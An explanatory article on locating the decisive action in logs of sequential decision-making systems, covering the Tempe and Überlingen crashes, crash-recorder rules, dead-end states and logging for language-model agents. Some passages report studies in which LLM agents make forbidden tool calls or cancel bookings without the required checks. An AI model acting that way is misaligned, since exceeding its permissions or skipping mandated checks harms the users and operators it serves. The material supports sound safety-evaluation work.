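# Tracing Failures in the Logs of Sequential Decision-Making Systems

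## Trajectories, unsafe zones and a worked example

Sequential decision-making systems act many times in a row, and each action changes the situation they face next. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots, game-playing programs and agents built on large language models. Engineers who test these systems in deployment, or close to it, log what the system observed, what it did and what happened in each run. When a run ends badly, they search the log for the action that led to the failure, which may have come long before the end. If a car enters a bend too fast and leaves the road some seconds later, most of the log covers the steering movements in between, which had little to do with the outcome.

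The 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, shows the difficulty. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an on-board system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its advisory conflicted with an instruction from air traffic control, and the pilots of one aircraft followed the controller. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, also count the design of TCAS as a factor, since its logic projects both flight paths forward on fixed assumptions and works poorly when people behave differently. An investigator could therefore name as the cause the controller's instruction, the pilots' decision to follow it, or the rules that engineers had set before the flights.

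Most logs are also too long for anyone to read carefully. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes an analyst who has to explain why an agent took a series of detours and delivered a shipment 20 hours late. One run may contain thousands or even millions of steps, and relatively few of them make much difference. In the video game Pong, the paddle's direction hardly matters while the ball is far away, but a wrong move when the ball is close can lose the point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of language-model agents and found that faults entered early, often before the step that human annotators had labelled as the decisive error. AI tools helped with the study's own annotation, so its placement of the faults may not be exact.

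### States, actions and values

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the textbook definitions. A *state* is the situation at one time step, ideally described in enough detail to decide what to do. An *action* is what the system chooses to do in that state. A state can be compact. In the versions of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, that give vertical advisories, it has five variables: the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the vertical rate of each, the previous advisory, and the time left until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. The actions are the advisories, such as an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more.

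A system seldom has access to the true state and has to infer it from an *observation*, such as a camera image or a transponder reply. Transponders report altitude in rounded steps, and estimates of an aircraft's bearing have errors that persist over time. ACAS X therefore uses a belief state, a set of possible states, each with a probability. It averages the value of each advisory over these states and picks the advisory with the highest average. Anyone reading a log should distinguish the true state from what the system observed, because an action can be wrong for the true state and still reasonable given the observation.

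A *policy*, written π, is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each state. In a given state, it may always pick the same action or pick among several with fixed probabilities. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of the environment in which a policy acts. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and a transition model P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The model assumes that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action (the Markov property). The transition model also represents chance events. In ACAS X, the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay, so the same advisory in the same state can lead to a good or bad outcome.

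One run of the system produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of its states and actions:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …)

A trajectory is also called an episode, an execution or, for a logged run, a trace. A *state-action pair* (sₜ, aₜ) is a situation together with the action the system took in it. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler et al., 2020) calls such a pair a decision. When a run fails, these pairs are the candidate causes.

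Logs of language-model agents fit the same scheme. In *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating risky steps, a trajectory is a list of numbered messages. The list opens with the task description and the available tools. It also contains the user's instructions, the agent's turns, and the results the tools return. Each agent turn records a thought and a tool call, and the tool call is the action. The messages so far are an observation rather than the full state, since a database behind a tool may contain facts the agent never looked up.

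The *reward* is a number that scores the immediate consequence of a step. The designers of ACAS X set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, because pilots stop trusting a system that raises needless alarms. The *return* adds up the rewards from step t onward,

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state, or from a state-action pair, when the system follows policy π afterwards:

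V^π(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, π]

Q^π(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a, π]

An action's value depends on the policy π followed afterwards. For example, turning onto an icy road has a different value for a driver who then slows down than for one who does not.

### Crashes, unsafe zones and near misses

An MDP does not specify which runs count as failures. Pouget and colleagues let the user define this with a function C(τ) that marks each trajectory as a pass or a fail. For example, a run might pass if the agent eventually reaches its destination, or if it earns at least 0.75 of the maximal reward. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists defining the safety property as the first step of validation, before choosing a search algorithm.

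A *crash* is the harm itself, such as two aircraft colliding or a robot hitting a wall. Crashes are hard to dispute but rare. Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions of jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours. Official reporting still starts from crashes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for example, collects reports on automated vehicles under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). According to NHTSA's summary, the manufacturers and operators named in the order must report crashes on public roads that meet specified criteria, so they do not have to report near misses.

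An *unsafe zone* is a set of states that somebody has declared unacceptable in advance, whether or not harm follows. Adaptive stress testing, a method that searches a simulator for a system's most likely failures, requires such a set to be defined first. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) note that the set can include states in which a car is too close to another road user, as well as collisions. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) uses a stricter definition of failure, in which a trajectory fails only if its final state is in the set.

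A *near miss* is a trajectory that comes close to harm but ends without it. How close it must come is again a matter of choice. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) gives every trajectory a score that rises with proximity to failure and counts the trajectory as a failure once its score passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold turns near misses into failures.

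Aviation defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Despite the name, this includes actual collisions, so it is an unsafe zone in the terms used here. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) targets this event rather than the collision itself when testing ACAS X, which lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. But Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten such events is a collision, and what brings aircraft this close may differ from what makes them collide.

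An agent that works on a database has no distance to measure, so *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looks for skipped checks instead. In one of its cases, an airline accepts cancellations within 24 hours of booking. A customer claims to have booked that morning, and the agent cancels without looking up the date. If the customer told the truth, the database ends up as it should, and a test that compares only final states records a success. For every tool call that changes the system's state, the method runs code that encodes the company's rules for that call and notes which facts the code has to look up. It then searches the earlier part of the trajectory for any call that would have supplied those facts. If it finds none, it counts the state-changing call as a near miss.

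Rabinovich and colleagues ran six language models on 50 airline tasks, four times each. Near misses occurred in 8–17% of the trajectories with state-changing calls, even though the outcome was correct. *PolicyGuide* (2026) later counted calls instead of trajectories and reported 25.4% for a plain agent on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks. The set-ups also differ, so the unit of counting explains at most part of the gap.

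The definition of failure affects which failures a search finds. Corso and colleagues simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with two pedestrians, and counted it as a failure when the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. The ordinary search returned 25 failures. In all of them, the lead car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved too close to it, which no driving policy could have prevented. When they rewarded the search for finding failures unlike its earlier ones, it again returned 25, but in four of them the lead car had braked too little, and in six the second car had followed too closely.

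Another experiment changed the definition of failure, counting a collision only if the car had broken a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for more than a chosen share of the time steps. Under the old definition, the car was blameless in most of the collisions that the search produced. When the search used the new definition, the car had driven improperly in every collision it produced, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the steps. However, the rules introduce their own bias, because they classify an action as improper only once a collision is imminent and so don't count bad choices made well before the danger arose.

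Agents with tools raise the same issue. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) labels each run separately for completing its task and for making a forbidden tool call. On 35 of 644 tasks, at least one run succeeded, but every successful run also made a forbidden call. An analyst would find these runs by searching for violations but not by searching for failed tasks. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a trajectory as unsafe if at least one executed action breaks a safety criterion, and leaves out actions that the agent only proposed or that a safeguard blocked. This definition suits a study of harm, but blocked actions are also evidence in a study of the agent's judgement.

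### The delivery robot

The following example and its numbers are fictitious, and it is small enough to check by hand. A robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer. At a junction it takes either a long, safe route or a short route that crosses a wet ramp. On the ramp it can drive fast and slide with probability 0.5, or drive slowly and slide with probability 0.1. A slide lasts five steps and always ends in a crash. The robot keeps steering and braking during the slide, but this has no effect. Each step of the slide is therefore a dead-end state, a state from which failure is certain whatever the system does next. If the robot does not slide, the parcel arrives.

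The log holds 100 runs:

| Route and speed | Runs | Crashes | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Short, slow | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Short, fast | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 18 | 18% |

The crash rates match the probabilities exactly, so sampling noise doesn't affect the arithmetic. A real log of this size would rarely show an exact match.

Let the reward be −1 for a crash and 0 for everything else, without discounting (γ = 1). The value of a state-action pair is then minus the probability that a crash follows. That gives −0.5 for driving fast on the ramp, −0.1 for driving slow, and −1 for every action during a slide. The value of turning onto the short route depends on how fast the robot will drive once it gets there.

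The definition of failure matters here too. If only crashes count as failures, 18 runs failed. If the operator declares the wet ramp an unsafe zone, 60 runs failed, 42 of them without harm. If the operator counts a fast crossing that ends safely as a near miss, the log contains 15 near misses. Treating the ramp as an unsafe zone also makes the responsible action easy to identify, because the turn at the junction is the only logged action before entry.

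In one of the 15 runs in which the robot went short, drove fast and crashed, the trajectory contains seven state-action pairs: the turn, the choice of speed and five actions during the slide. Even with the crash defined as the failure, we still have to determine which of these actions caused it.

An engineer who starts at the end of the log will see the slide first. It includes five of the seven actions, the last of them immediately before the impact. A different steering command during the slide looks like an obvious fix to anyone who does not know that the wheels had lost their grip.

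Speed on the ramp is another possible explanation. On the same ramp, 3 of 30 slow runs and 15 of 30 fast runs crashed. The other 15 fast runs delivered their parcels, so driving fast did not make a crash certain.

Or the engineer may trace the failure back to the junction. None of the 40 runs on the long route crashed, and the robot would not have had to choose a speed on a wet ramp if it had not turned onto the short route. But in 27 of the 30 runs where the robot made the same turn and then took the ramp slowly, it arrived without trouble.

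## What a log must contain for a failure to be traced

The engineer can compare the choice at the junction with the choice of speed only if the log records both, with enough information to explain each. If the robot drove fast because its sensors misread the wet ramp as dry, the engineer has to fix the sensors, but if it detected the water and drove fast anyway, the engineer has to change the policy. The logged positions and speeds would look the same in both cases, so the engineer could not tell from them which fix is needed.

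### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. An experimental automated driving system controlled the car, a modified Volvo XC90, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the system's own data:

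| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (by lidar) | Stays in place | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stays in place | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between staying in place and the next lane | None |
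| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stays in place, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

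Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, which left enough time to stop, since full braking from 44 mph would have taken 2.1 seconds. But the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software dropped the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it therefore predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane, and neither path crossed the car's. It could have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

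The system predicted a bicycle in the car's lane 1.2 seconds before impact. By then it could no longer avoid the collision without braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g). For such emergencies, Uber had programmed a one-second pause in braking, called action suppression. During the pause, the operator could take over while the system checked whether the hazard was real. Uber told investigators that it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. When the pause ended, braking within the limit still could not prevent the crash, and the design did not allow the car to brake hard only to make a crash less severe.

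Much of this did not show in the car's movement. Its speed fell from 44.6 to 39 mph in the last two and a half seconds. According to the planning data, the car had begun to slow for a right turn at the next intersection, under a plan the system generated 3.6 seconds before impact. Without that data, the drop in speed could be mistaken for a late reaction to the woman.

An inward-facing camera showed the operator looking down from about six seconds until about one second before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which operators communicate with the driving system, but its log contained no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Records from a video-streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment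 of safety risks among the contributing factors.

The camera and the streaming records would have been enough to show that the operator was distracted. Investigators also used the positions logged by the driving system to work out that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. They needed the system's internal data to discover the repeated reclassification and the braking pause. Volvo's factory-fitted control modules, which held between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, confirmed the car's movements but not the reasons for them.

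### The contents of a log

The log should contain observations as the system received them. In Tempe, radar and lidar located the woman more than three seconds before she appeared in the forward-facing video, which shows her only about two seconds before impact. An analyst who had only the video might conclude that no system could have reacted sooner. The video is also a poor guide to what a person could have seen, because investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the recording. Without the original sensor data, an analyst cannot tell whether a sensor missed an object or the software misinterpreted a good signal.

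Internal estimates are what the system infers from its observations, such as the class of an object, its predicted path, or the probabilities that ACAS X assigns to possible states. If the Tempe log had contained detections without classes and predictions, investigators would have known that the car detected the woman and drove on, but not that the software kept discarding her earlier positions.

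A log must record both the action the system commanded and the action the machine executed. In the Tempe crash, the system planned a slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took the wheel 0.18 seconds later. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not establish whether the slowdown had started by then. This uncertainty hardly affects the explanation of the crash, but in other failures the only fault is that the machine did not do what the system commanded.

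A log should include the alternatives a system rejected, which are easy to leave out because they never happened. The Tempe system planned to pass to the right of the woman, then abandoned the plan 0.3 seconds later when her predicted position made it impossible. A log of executed actions would omit this plan because the car never swerved. Systems that score every available action can log the scores too. With the scores of all the ACAS X advisories, for example, an engineer can check whether the chosen one was much better than the others or only slightly better. Without them, the engineer has to recompute the scores, which requires the same software and the same inputs.

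A log must record the operating mode, because the mode determines who or what is in control and which safeguards are active. Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving the car, and the module that should have logged the braking system's activity was empty. An analyst who didn't know the mode could take the empty record as evidence of a fault in the brakes. About 19 minutes before the crash, Uber's system disengaged, and the operator drove for about ten seconds before switching it back on. Without a record of the mode, an analyst would attribute her driving to the software.

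The log must record the software version to identify the program that produced it. The Tempe car ran version 2018.071.3pl. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. An engineer who fed the Tempe sensor data into the newer program might see it predict the crossing and look for the fault elsewhere. For a learned policy, the version has to identify the trained parameters as well as the code around them.

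A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. If a policy picks among actions at random, it may choose differently when an engineer reruns it from the same state, so the engineer can't tell whether a better outcome came from a repair or from chance. Reusing the logged seed rules out the program's own random choices as the cause, provided that the rest of the computation is repeatable. The seed doesn't control chance events in the world, such as whether the delivery robot slides at the same point on a real ramp, which is one reason why engineers prefer to replay failures in a simulator.

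Timestamps show the order of entries and the time between them. In the Tempe crash, 1.2 seconds passed between recognition of the emergency and impact, so a one-second error in either the system's clock or the operator's would have changed the account of who had time to act. Clock errors are a bigger problem when an investigation combines records from several devices, as the Tempe investigation did with the driving system, cameras, tablet and phone.

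Machines often record the outcome badly, even when it may seem too obvious to log. In the Tempe car, the airbags did not deploy, and the driver's seat belt tightened 1.7 seconds after impact because a function that detects cars running off the road had registered a possible departure. An analyst with only that module's data might look for a car that had left the road. A useful outcome record also distinguishes harm from entry into an unsafe zone. If the robot's log records only "delivered", an analyst can't tell the 15 fast crossings that ended safely from deliveries by the long route.

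### When the machine does not carry out the command

Suppose the robot commands slow driving on the ramp, but a faulty motor controller makes it drive fast. If the log contains only the executed speed, the policy appears to have commanded fast driving. If it contains only the command, the resulting crashes are attributed to slow driving, which makes the ramp look more slippery than it is. When the log contains both, a reader can see that the executed speed didn't match the command.

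When the log omits the executed actions, an engineer can sometimes infer the fault from the states. In *Diagnosing Non-Intermittent Anomalies in Reinforcement Learning Policy Executions*, Natan, Stern and Kalech (2024) compare the logged states with a simulation of the policy running on a healthy machine. They illustrate the method with MountainCar, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley has to build up speed to climb the hill on its right. In a healthy run, the car accelerates right for three steps, coasts for two, accelerates left for three and accelerates right for two, which takes it to its goal. In the faulty run, every attempt to accelerate left fails and the car coasts instead. The log holds only the starting state and the states after steps 5, 7 and 10.

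One of the paper's algorithms, which assumes nothing about how the fault behaves, simulates the healthy run and looks for the first logged state that differs from the simulation. The state after step 5 matches the simulation and the state after step 7 does not, so the algorithm returns steps 5, 6 and 7 as candidates for the first failed action. By the paper's own proof, it could have left out step 5, since the action at that step led to a matching state. The first failed action was at step 6. If the log holds a state every *k* steps, *k* candidates remain, so the method locates a fault less precisely when the gaps in the log are larger.

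The other algorithm starts from a list of possible faults and simulates a run for each. A fault that turned right accelerations into coasting would have produced a state that differed from the log at step 5, and one that turned left accelerations into right accelerations would have done so at step 7. Only the fault that turns left accelerations into coasting matches every logged state, so the engineer learns what broke and roughly when.

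Natan and colleagues tested both algorithms on four simulated tasks and varied the share of states in the log. Logging more states made the algorithms up to 6.5 times faster. The experiments measured only running time, so they do not show how narrow the diagnoses would be in practice.

The method also assumes that the policy and the simulator are deterministic and that a faulty action fails in the same way every time. The robot's ramp violates the first assumption, because a simulated crossing without a slide would differ from a logged crossing with one, even though every part of the robot worked. A loose connection that fails only sometimes would violate the second, and because each of *n* actions may or may not have failed, there can be up to 2ⁿ possible runs to check.

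### Sampling rates, triggers and recording windows

Even a log with the right contents can miss the decisive moment if it samples too slowly or covers too short a period. A recorder that takes *f* samples per second can miss any event shorter than 1/*f* seconds. At two samples per second (2 Hz), a driver can press and release the brake between samples. In the Tempe crash, the system switched its classification of the woman several times between vehicle and unknown object over 1.1 seconds. A 2 Hz log would have taken two or three samples in that time, and they could all have shown the same class.

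The recording window is the stretch of time the recorder keeps. In the delivery robot's failed run, a recorder that keeps the last five steps holds only the slide. A six-step window would also include the choice of speed, and a seven-step window would add the turn at the junction.

Many recorders save data only after a trigger. They write continuously to a temporary buffer, overwriting the oldest data. When a sensor detects a crash, they copy the buffer to permanent memory. This reduces storage, but the analyst sees only the runs that set off the trigger. A crash trigger on the robot would save 18 of the 100 runs. The analyst would find that the robot had driven fast in 15 of them, but could not work out that half of all fast crossings ended in a crash, because the successful ones would not have been saved.

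A trigger can also miss serious harm. The restraint module in the Tempe car treated a loss of 7 mph within one second as a sudden deceleration. The car slowed only from 39 to 37 mph between the instant before impact and 0.7 seconds after it. Collisions with pedestrians are hard to detect with such a threshold, and some groups commenting on the US rules for crash recorders asked for a trigger that would include them.

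Those rules apply to event data recorders, devices that store technical data from just before and during a crash. They set minimum standards for any recorder in a light vehicle but do not require manufacturers to install one. The regulator estimates that 99.5% of model year 2021 light vehicles had a compliant recorder. The minimum set in 2006 was five seconds of pre-crash data at 2 Hz. In December 2024, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised it to 20 seconds at 10 Hz, which increases the samples of each measurement from about 10 to about 200. The change covers seven measurements. Every recorder must store three of them: speed, throttle or accelerator position, and whether the brake is on. The other four, engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control and steering, fall under the rule only if the recorder saves them.

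The longer window is based on a study by researchers at Virginia Tech. They examined recorder data from real crashes and found that five seconds of data missed the start of evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of road departures. They then used recordings of everyday driving to time drivers' actions before crashes and near-crashes. To cover 90% of cases, a recorder needs up to 12.3 seconds for rear-end crashes and up to 18.6 seconds for intersections, where an investigator may want to know whether a driver ran a stop sign. General Motors, which had already extended its recorders to eight seconds, told NHTSA that eight seconds was more than enough. The engineering society SAE objected that the additional seconds would nearly always show a car driving steadily.

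No manufacturer has to meet the new standard yet. The 2024 rule set a compliance date of 1 September 2027, but carmakers petitioned for more time. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published in May, replaced that date with a phase-in. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from 1 September 2028, half from 2029, three quarters from 2030 and all from 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032. The industry argued that the longer recording may need more memory and larger capacitors, which power the recorder if the crash cuts off the battery. It also warned that some companies might disable their recorders rather than rush a redesign. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed little more than new software and a little memory.

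Even the new standard allows imprecise timing. A sample labelled one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself, a range longer than the braking pause in Tempe. The recorder also doesn't synchronise its measurements, which makes it harder to match a driver's command to the car's response. A higher sampling rate reduces this uncertainty.

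A recorder that met the 2031 standard would have covered the entire encounter in Tempe, recording speed, braking and possibly steering ten times a second. It would have shown the car slowing slightly, but not the planned turn that explains why. It would also have left out the classification, the predicted path and the braking pause, because none of these is among the seven measurements. Engineers wrote the standard to reconstruct how a vehicle moved and what its driver did, so it doesn't cover the decisions that software makes in a self-driving car.

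A different device, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), records part of what is missing. NHTSA describes its entries as timestamped flags that distinguish human from machine operation, whereas an event data recorder stores a continuous series of measurements. For Tempe, these flags would show who was driving and when the operator took over, but not why the system failed to brake. A standards group of the engineering association IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt its DSSAD standard for US vehicles. NHTSA declined because the proposal was outside the scope of the rule. The agency is taking part in United Nations work on a global regulation for automated driving, which may include DSSAD requirements. If the United States votes for that regulation, NHTSA must begin a separate process to consider adopting it domestically.

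### Logs of language-model agents

Software agents have no equivalent of the airbag sensor that triggers a car's data recorder, but a run is mostly text, so developers can often keep all of it. The difficulty is choosing what to record and where in the system to record it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares logging methods by where they log, what they log and how.

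*Where* refers to the level of the system at which events are logged. Execution-level logging groups all events of one run, so an analyst can follow them in order. Invocation-level logging records individual calls to a model or a tool. Communication-level logging records messages between agents or other components. If one agent asks another to look up a booking date but passes on the wrong booking number, the tool call will look correct because it returns the right date for the number it received. An analyst needs the message between the two agents to find the error.

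The survey lists five things under *what*: the execution context (which agents took part and what state they were in), inputs and results, runtime metadata such as timestamps and cost, reasoning, and permissions. For inputs and results, Wang and colleagues require the actual content. A log may contain thousands of lines with the name, time and status of every operation and still omit what the agent asked for or got back. A reader can find the near misses in the airline tasks, where an agent cancelled a booking without checking its date, only if the log lists every earlier lookup with its arguments and results.

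Permission entries record what the agent was allowed to do when it acted. Without them, an analyst who finds that an agent deleted a file cannot tell whether the agent broke a rule or used a permission that somebody withdrew the next day. Reasoning entries hold the plans or explanations that the agent wrote before acting, which may not reflect what caused the action.

The survey's criteria do not include random seeds or a separate entry for the model version, although its example log contains model identifiers. Seeds and model versions matter here for the same reasons as in a robot. Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can lead to different tool calls.

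*How* describes where events are captured. Developers can build logging into the agent's framework, using wrappers or hooks around its functions, or they can intercept traffic at a boundary, such as the gateway through which all tool calls pass. Built-in logging can record prompts, plans and internal state, but it misses anything the developers did not instrument. Interception requires no change to the agent and captures the calls that went out, but not the context that led to them. A developer who uses both gets the equivalent of a record of commanded and executed actions. If the framework logs a refund of $50 and the gateway logs one of $500, the fault lies in the software between them.

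The log should also begin before the agent's first step. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts faults from before a run among an agent's anomalies, because the outcome depends heavily on the initial prompts. The system prompt often describes the available tools. If one of these descriptions gives the wrong unit for an amount of money, every later call may use that unit, and an analyst who has only the agent's own turns won't find the original mistake.

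## When a failure becomes unavoidable

With a complete log, an engineer can check at each state in the failed run whether the robot could still have delivered the parcel. It could at the junction and on the ramp, but not once the slide had begun. That rules out the five actions during the slide as causes.

### Dead-end states

*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines a dead-end as a state from which every trajectory reaches an undesired terminal state with probability 1 after a finite, possibly random, number of steps. Fatemi and colleagues studied dead-ends because they slow down programs that learn by trial and error. A program can go on acting long after failure has become unavoidable, which wastes training steps. They assume that the environment signals when the program enters an undesired terminal state. The environment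 gives no such signal at a dead-end, which may come much earlier.

A dead-end state differs from the failure itself because the run is still going on. During the slide, the robot is intact and keeps steering. A dead end also differs from an unsafe zone because nobody has to declare it. The states of the slide are dead ends whether or not anyone has listed them. The operator may declare the wet ramp unsafe, but the ramp is risky rather than a dead end. A robot may crash there at either speed, but it may also arrive, and 42 of the 60 robots that entered the ramp came out unharmed.

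Whether a state is a dead end depends on which actions count as available. In the Tempe crash, the car was in a dead end 1.2 seconds before impact if it could brake only within Uber's limit, but it may not have been if harder braking counts as available.

Irreversible states are also easy to confuse with dead ends. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without anyone resetting them, concerns states from which a robot cannot return to where it started. A delivered parcel may be as irreversible as a crash, so an analyst also has to know whether success is still possible. The states alone may not reveal this. If an object has fallen to the floor out of a robot's reach, the log repeats the same state, just as it would if the object were resting on a table. *REVERSAL-BENCH* therefore tests in a simulator whether the robot can still return.

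A system can also be stuck only because of its own policy. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes between a dead end for one policy, where that policy never reaches the goal, and a dead end for every policy. For example, a robot whose software never reverses can be stuck in a narrow alley that it could back out of with different software. Confusing the two kinds of dead end produces false alarms. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023), an earlier method that estimates danger under the system's task policy can mistake safe states for dead ends if the system has rarely explored them.

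### The minimum probability of failure

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) finds dead ends in logged data using a value function whose rewards depend only on how a run ends. As in the robot example, the reward is −1 for a bad ending and 0 for everything else, with no discounting, so the expected return is minus the probability of failure.

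Let Q_D(s, a) be the highest value that any policy can achieve after action a in state s. The policy with the highest value has the lowest probability of failure, so −Q_D(s, a) is the minimum probability of failure after that action. With discounting, later failures would count for less, and −Q_D(s, a) would no longer be a probability.

The Bellman equation calculates the value of an action from the values one step later:

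Q_D(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r_D(s, a, s′) + max Q_D(s′, a′)]

The sum covers all possible next states s′, r_D is the reward of −1 or 0, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Driving fast on the ramp leads to a slide (reward −1) or a delivery (reward 0), each with probability 0.5, so its value is −0.5. Driving slowly has a value of −0.1. The turn onto the short route always leads to the ramp, where the better action is driving slowly, so the turn also has a value of −0.1.

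Fatemi and colleagues prove that this minimum probability has three parts:

−Q_D = F_D + P_D + M_D

All four terms refer to the same action in the same state. F_D is the probability that the run fails immediately, and P_D is the probability that the next state is a dead end. M_D is the probability that neither happens at the next step but the run still fails later, even with the safest actions. For fast driving, P_D is 0.5 and the other terms are 0. For the turn, only M_D is above 0, because the ramp is not a dead end but even slow driving there has a 10% risk of failure.

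A state is a dead end exactly when Q_D is −1 for every action in it. In the Bellman equation, an action's value is an average over possible next states, none of which can contribute less than −1. The average can therefore be −1 only if every possible next state is a failure or another dead end.

The main theorem also shows that one threshold, between −1 and 0, works for all states. Actions that are certain to lead to failure or a dead end have a value of −1, and all other actions have values at or above the threshold. For the robot, the riskiest action outside the slide is driving fast, which has a value of −0.5, so a threshold of −0.75 separates the two groups. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, which may have to be very close to −1 in a large environment.

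Values learned from data contain errors, so the method trains a second neural network as a check. The D-network estimates Q_D. The R-network estimates Q_R, the maximum probability of success, using a reward of +1 for a good ending and 0 for everything else. Q_R is 0 in a dead end. The method flags an action only if both estimates fall below their thresholds, so a false alarm requires both networks to be wrong about the same action. The R-network would be redundant if the values were exact and the threshold were known.

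Fatemi and colleagues also limit how often a policy may choose a risky action:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If an action leads to failure or a dead end with a probability of at least 80%, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. The rule comes from the 2019 work on exploration, where a program must keep trying different actions to learn. It is a weak safeguard for a system in use. Under this rule, the robot may take the short route up to 90% of the time and drive fast on the ramp up to 50%. In the log, it took the short route in 60% of runs and drove fast in half of those, so it obeyed the rule and still crashed 18 times.

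The method's first test was a small grid world called Life-Gate, where the correct answer is known. On some squares, the agent drifts towards a "death gate" whatever it does, and it cannot tell these squares from the others. With thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7, the learned values identified most of these dead ends. They missed some in the top row because training had stopped before the values settled.

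### Dividing the risk of one crash

The minimum probability of failure also shows how risk built up in the run in which the robot took the short route, drove fast and crashed. It is 0 at the junction, because the long route is safe. Turning onto the short route raises it to 0.1, and choosing to drive fast raises it to 0.5. The start of the slide raises it to 1, so the actions during the slide add nothing. The turn accounts for 0.1 of the risk, the choice of speed for 0.4 and chance for 0.5, since a fast crossing leads to a slide only half the time.

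This calculation assumes the best possible continuation after each step. If the robot instead carries on as it usually does in the log, its risk of crashing is 0.18 at the start (18 of 100 runs crashed), 0.30 after the turn (18 of 60) and 0.50 after the choice to drive fast (15 of 30).

| Event in the failed run | Risk afterwards, best continuation | Added | Risk afterwards, logged behaviour | Added |
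|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | 0.18 | – |
| Turn onto the short route | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Choice to drive fast | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Slide begins (chance) | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Five actions during the slide | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

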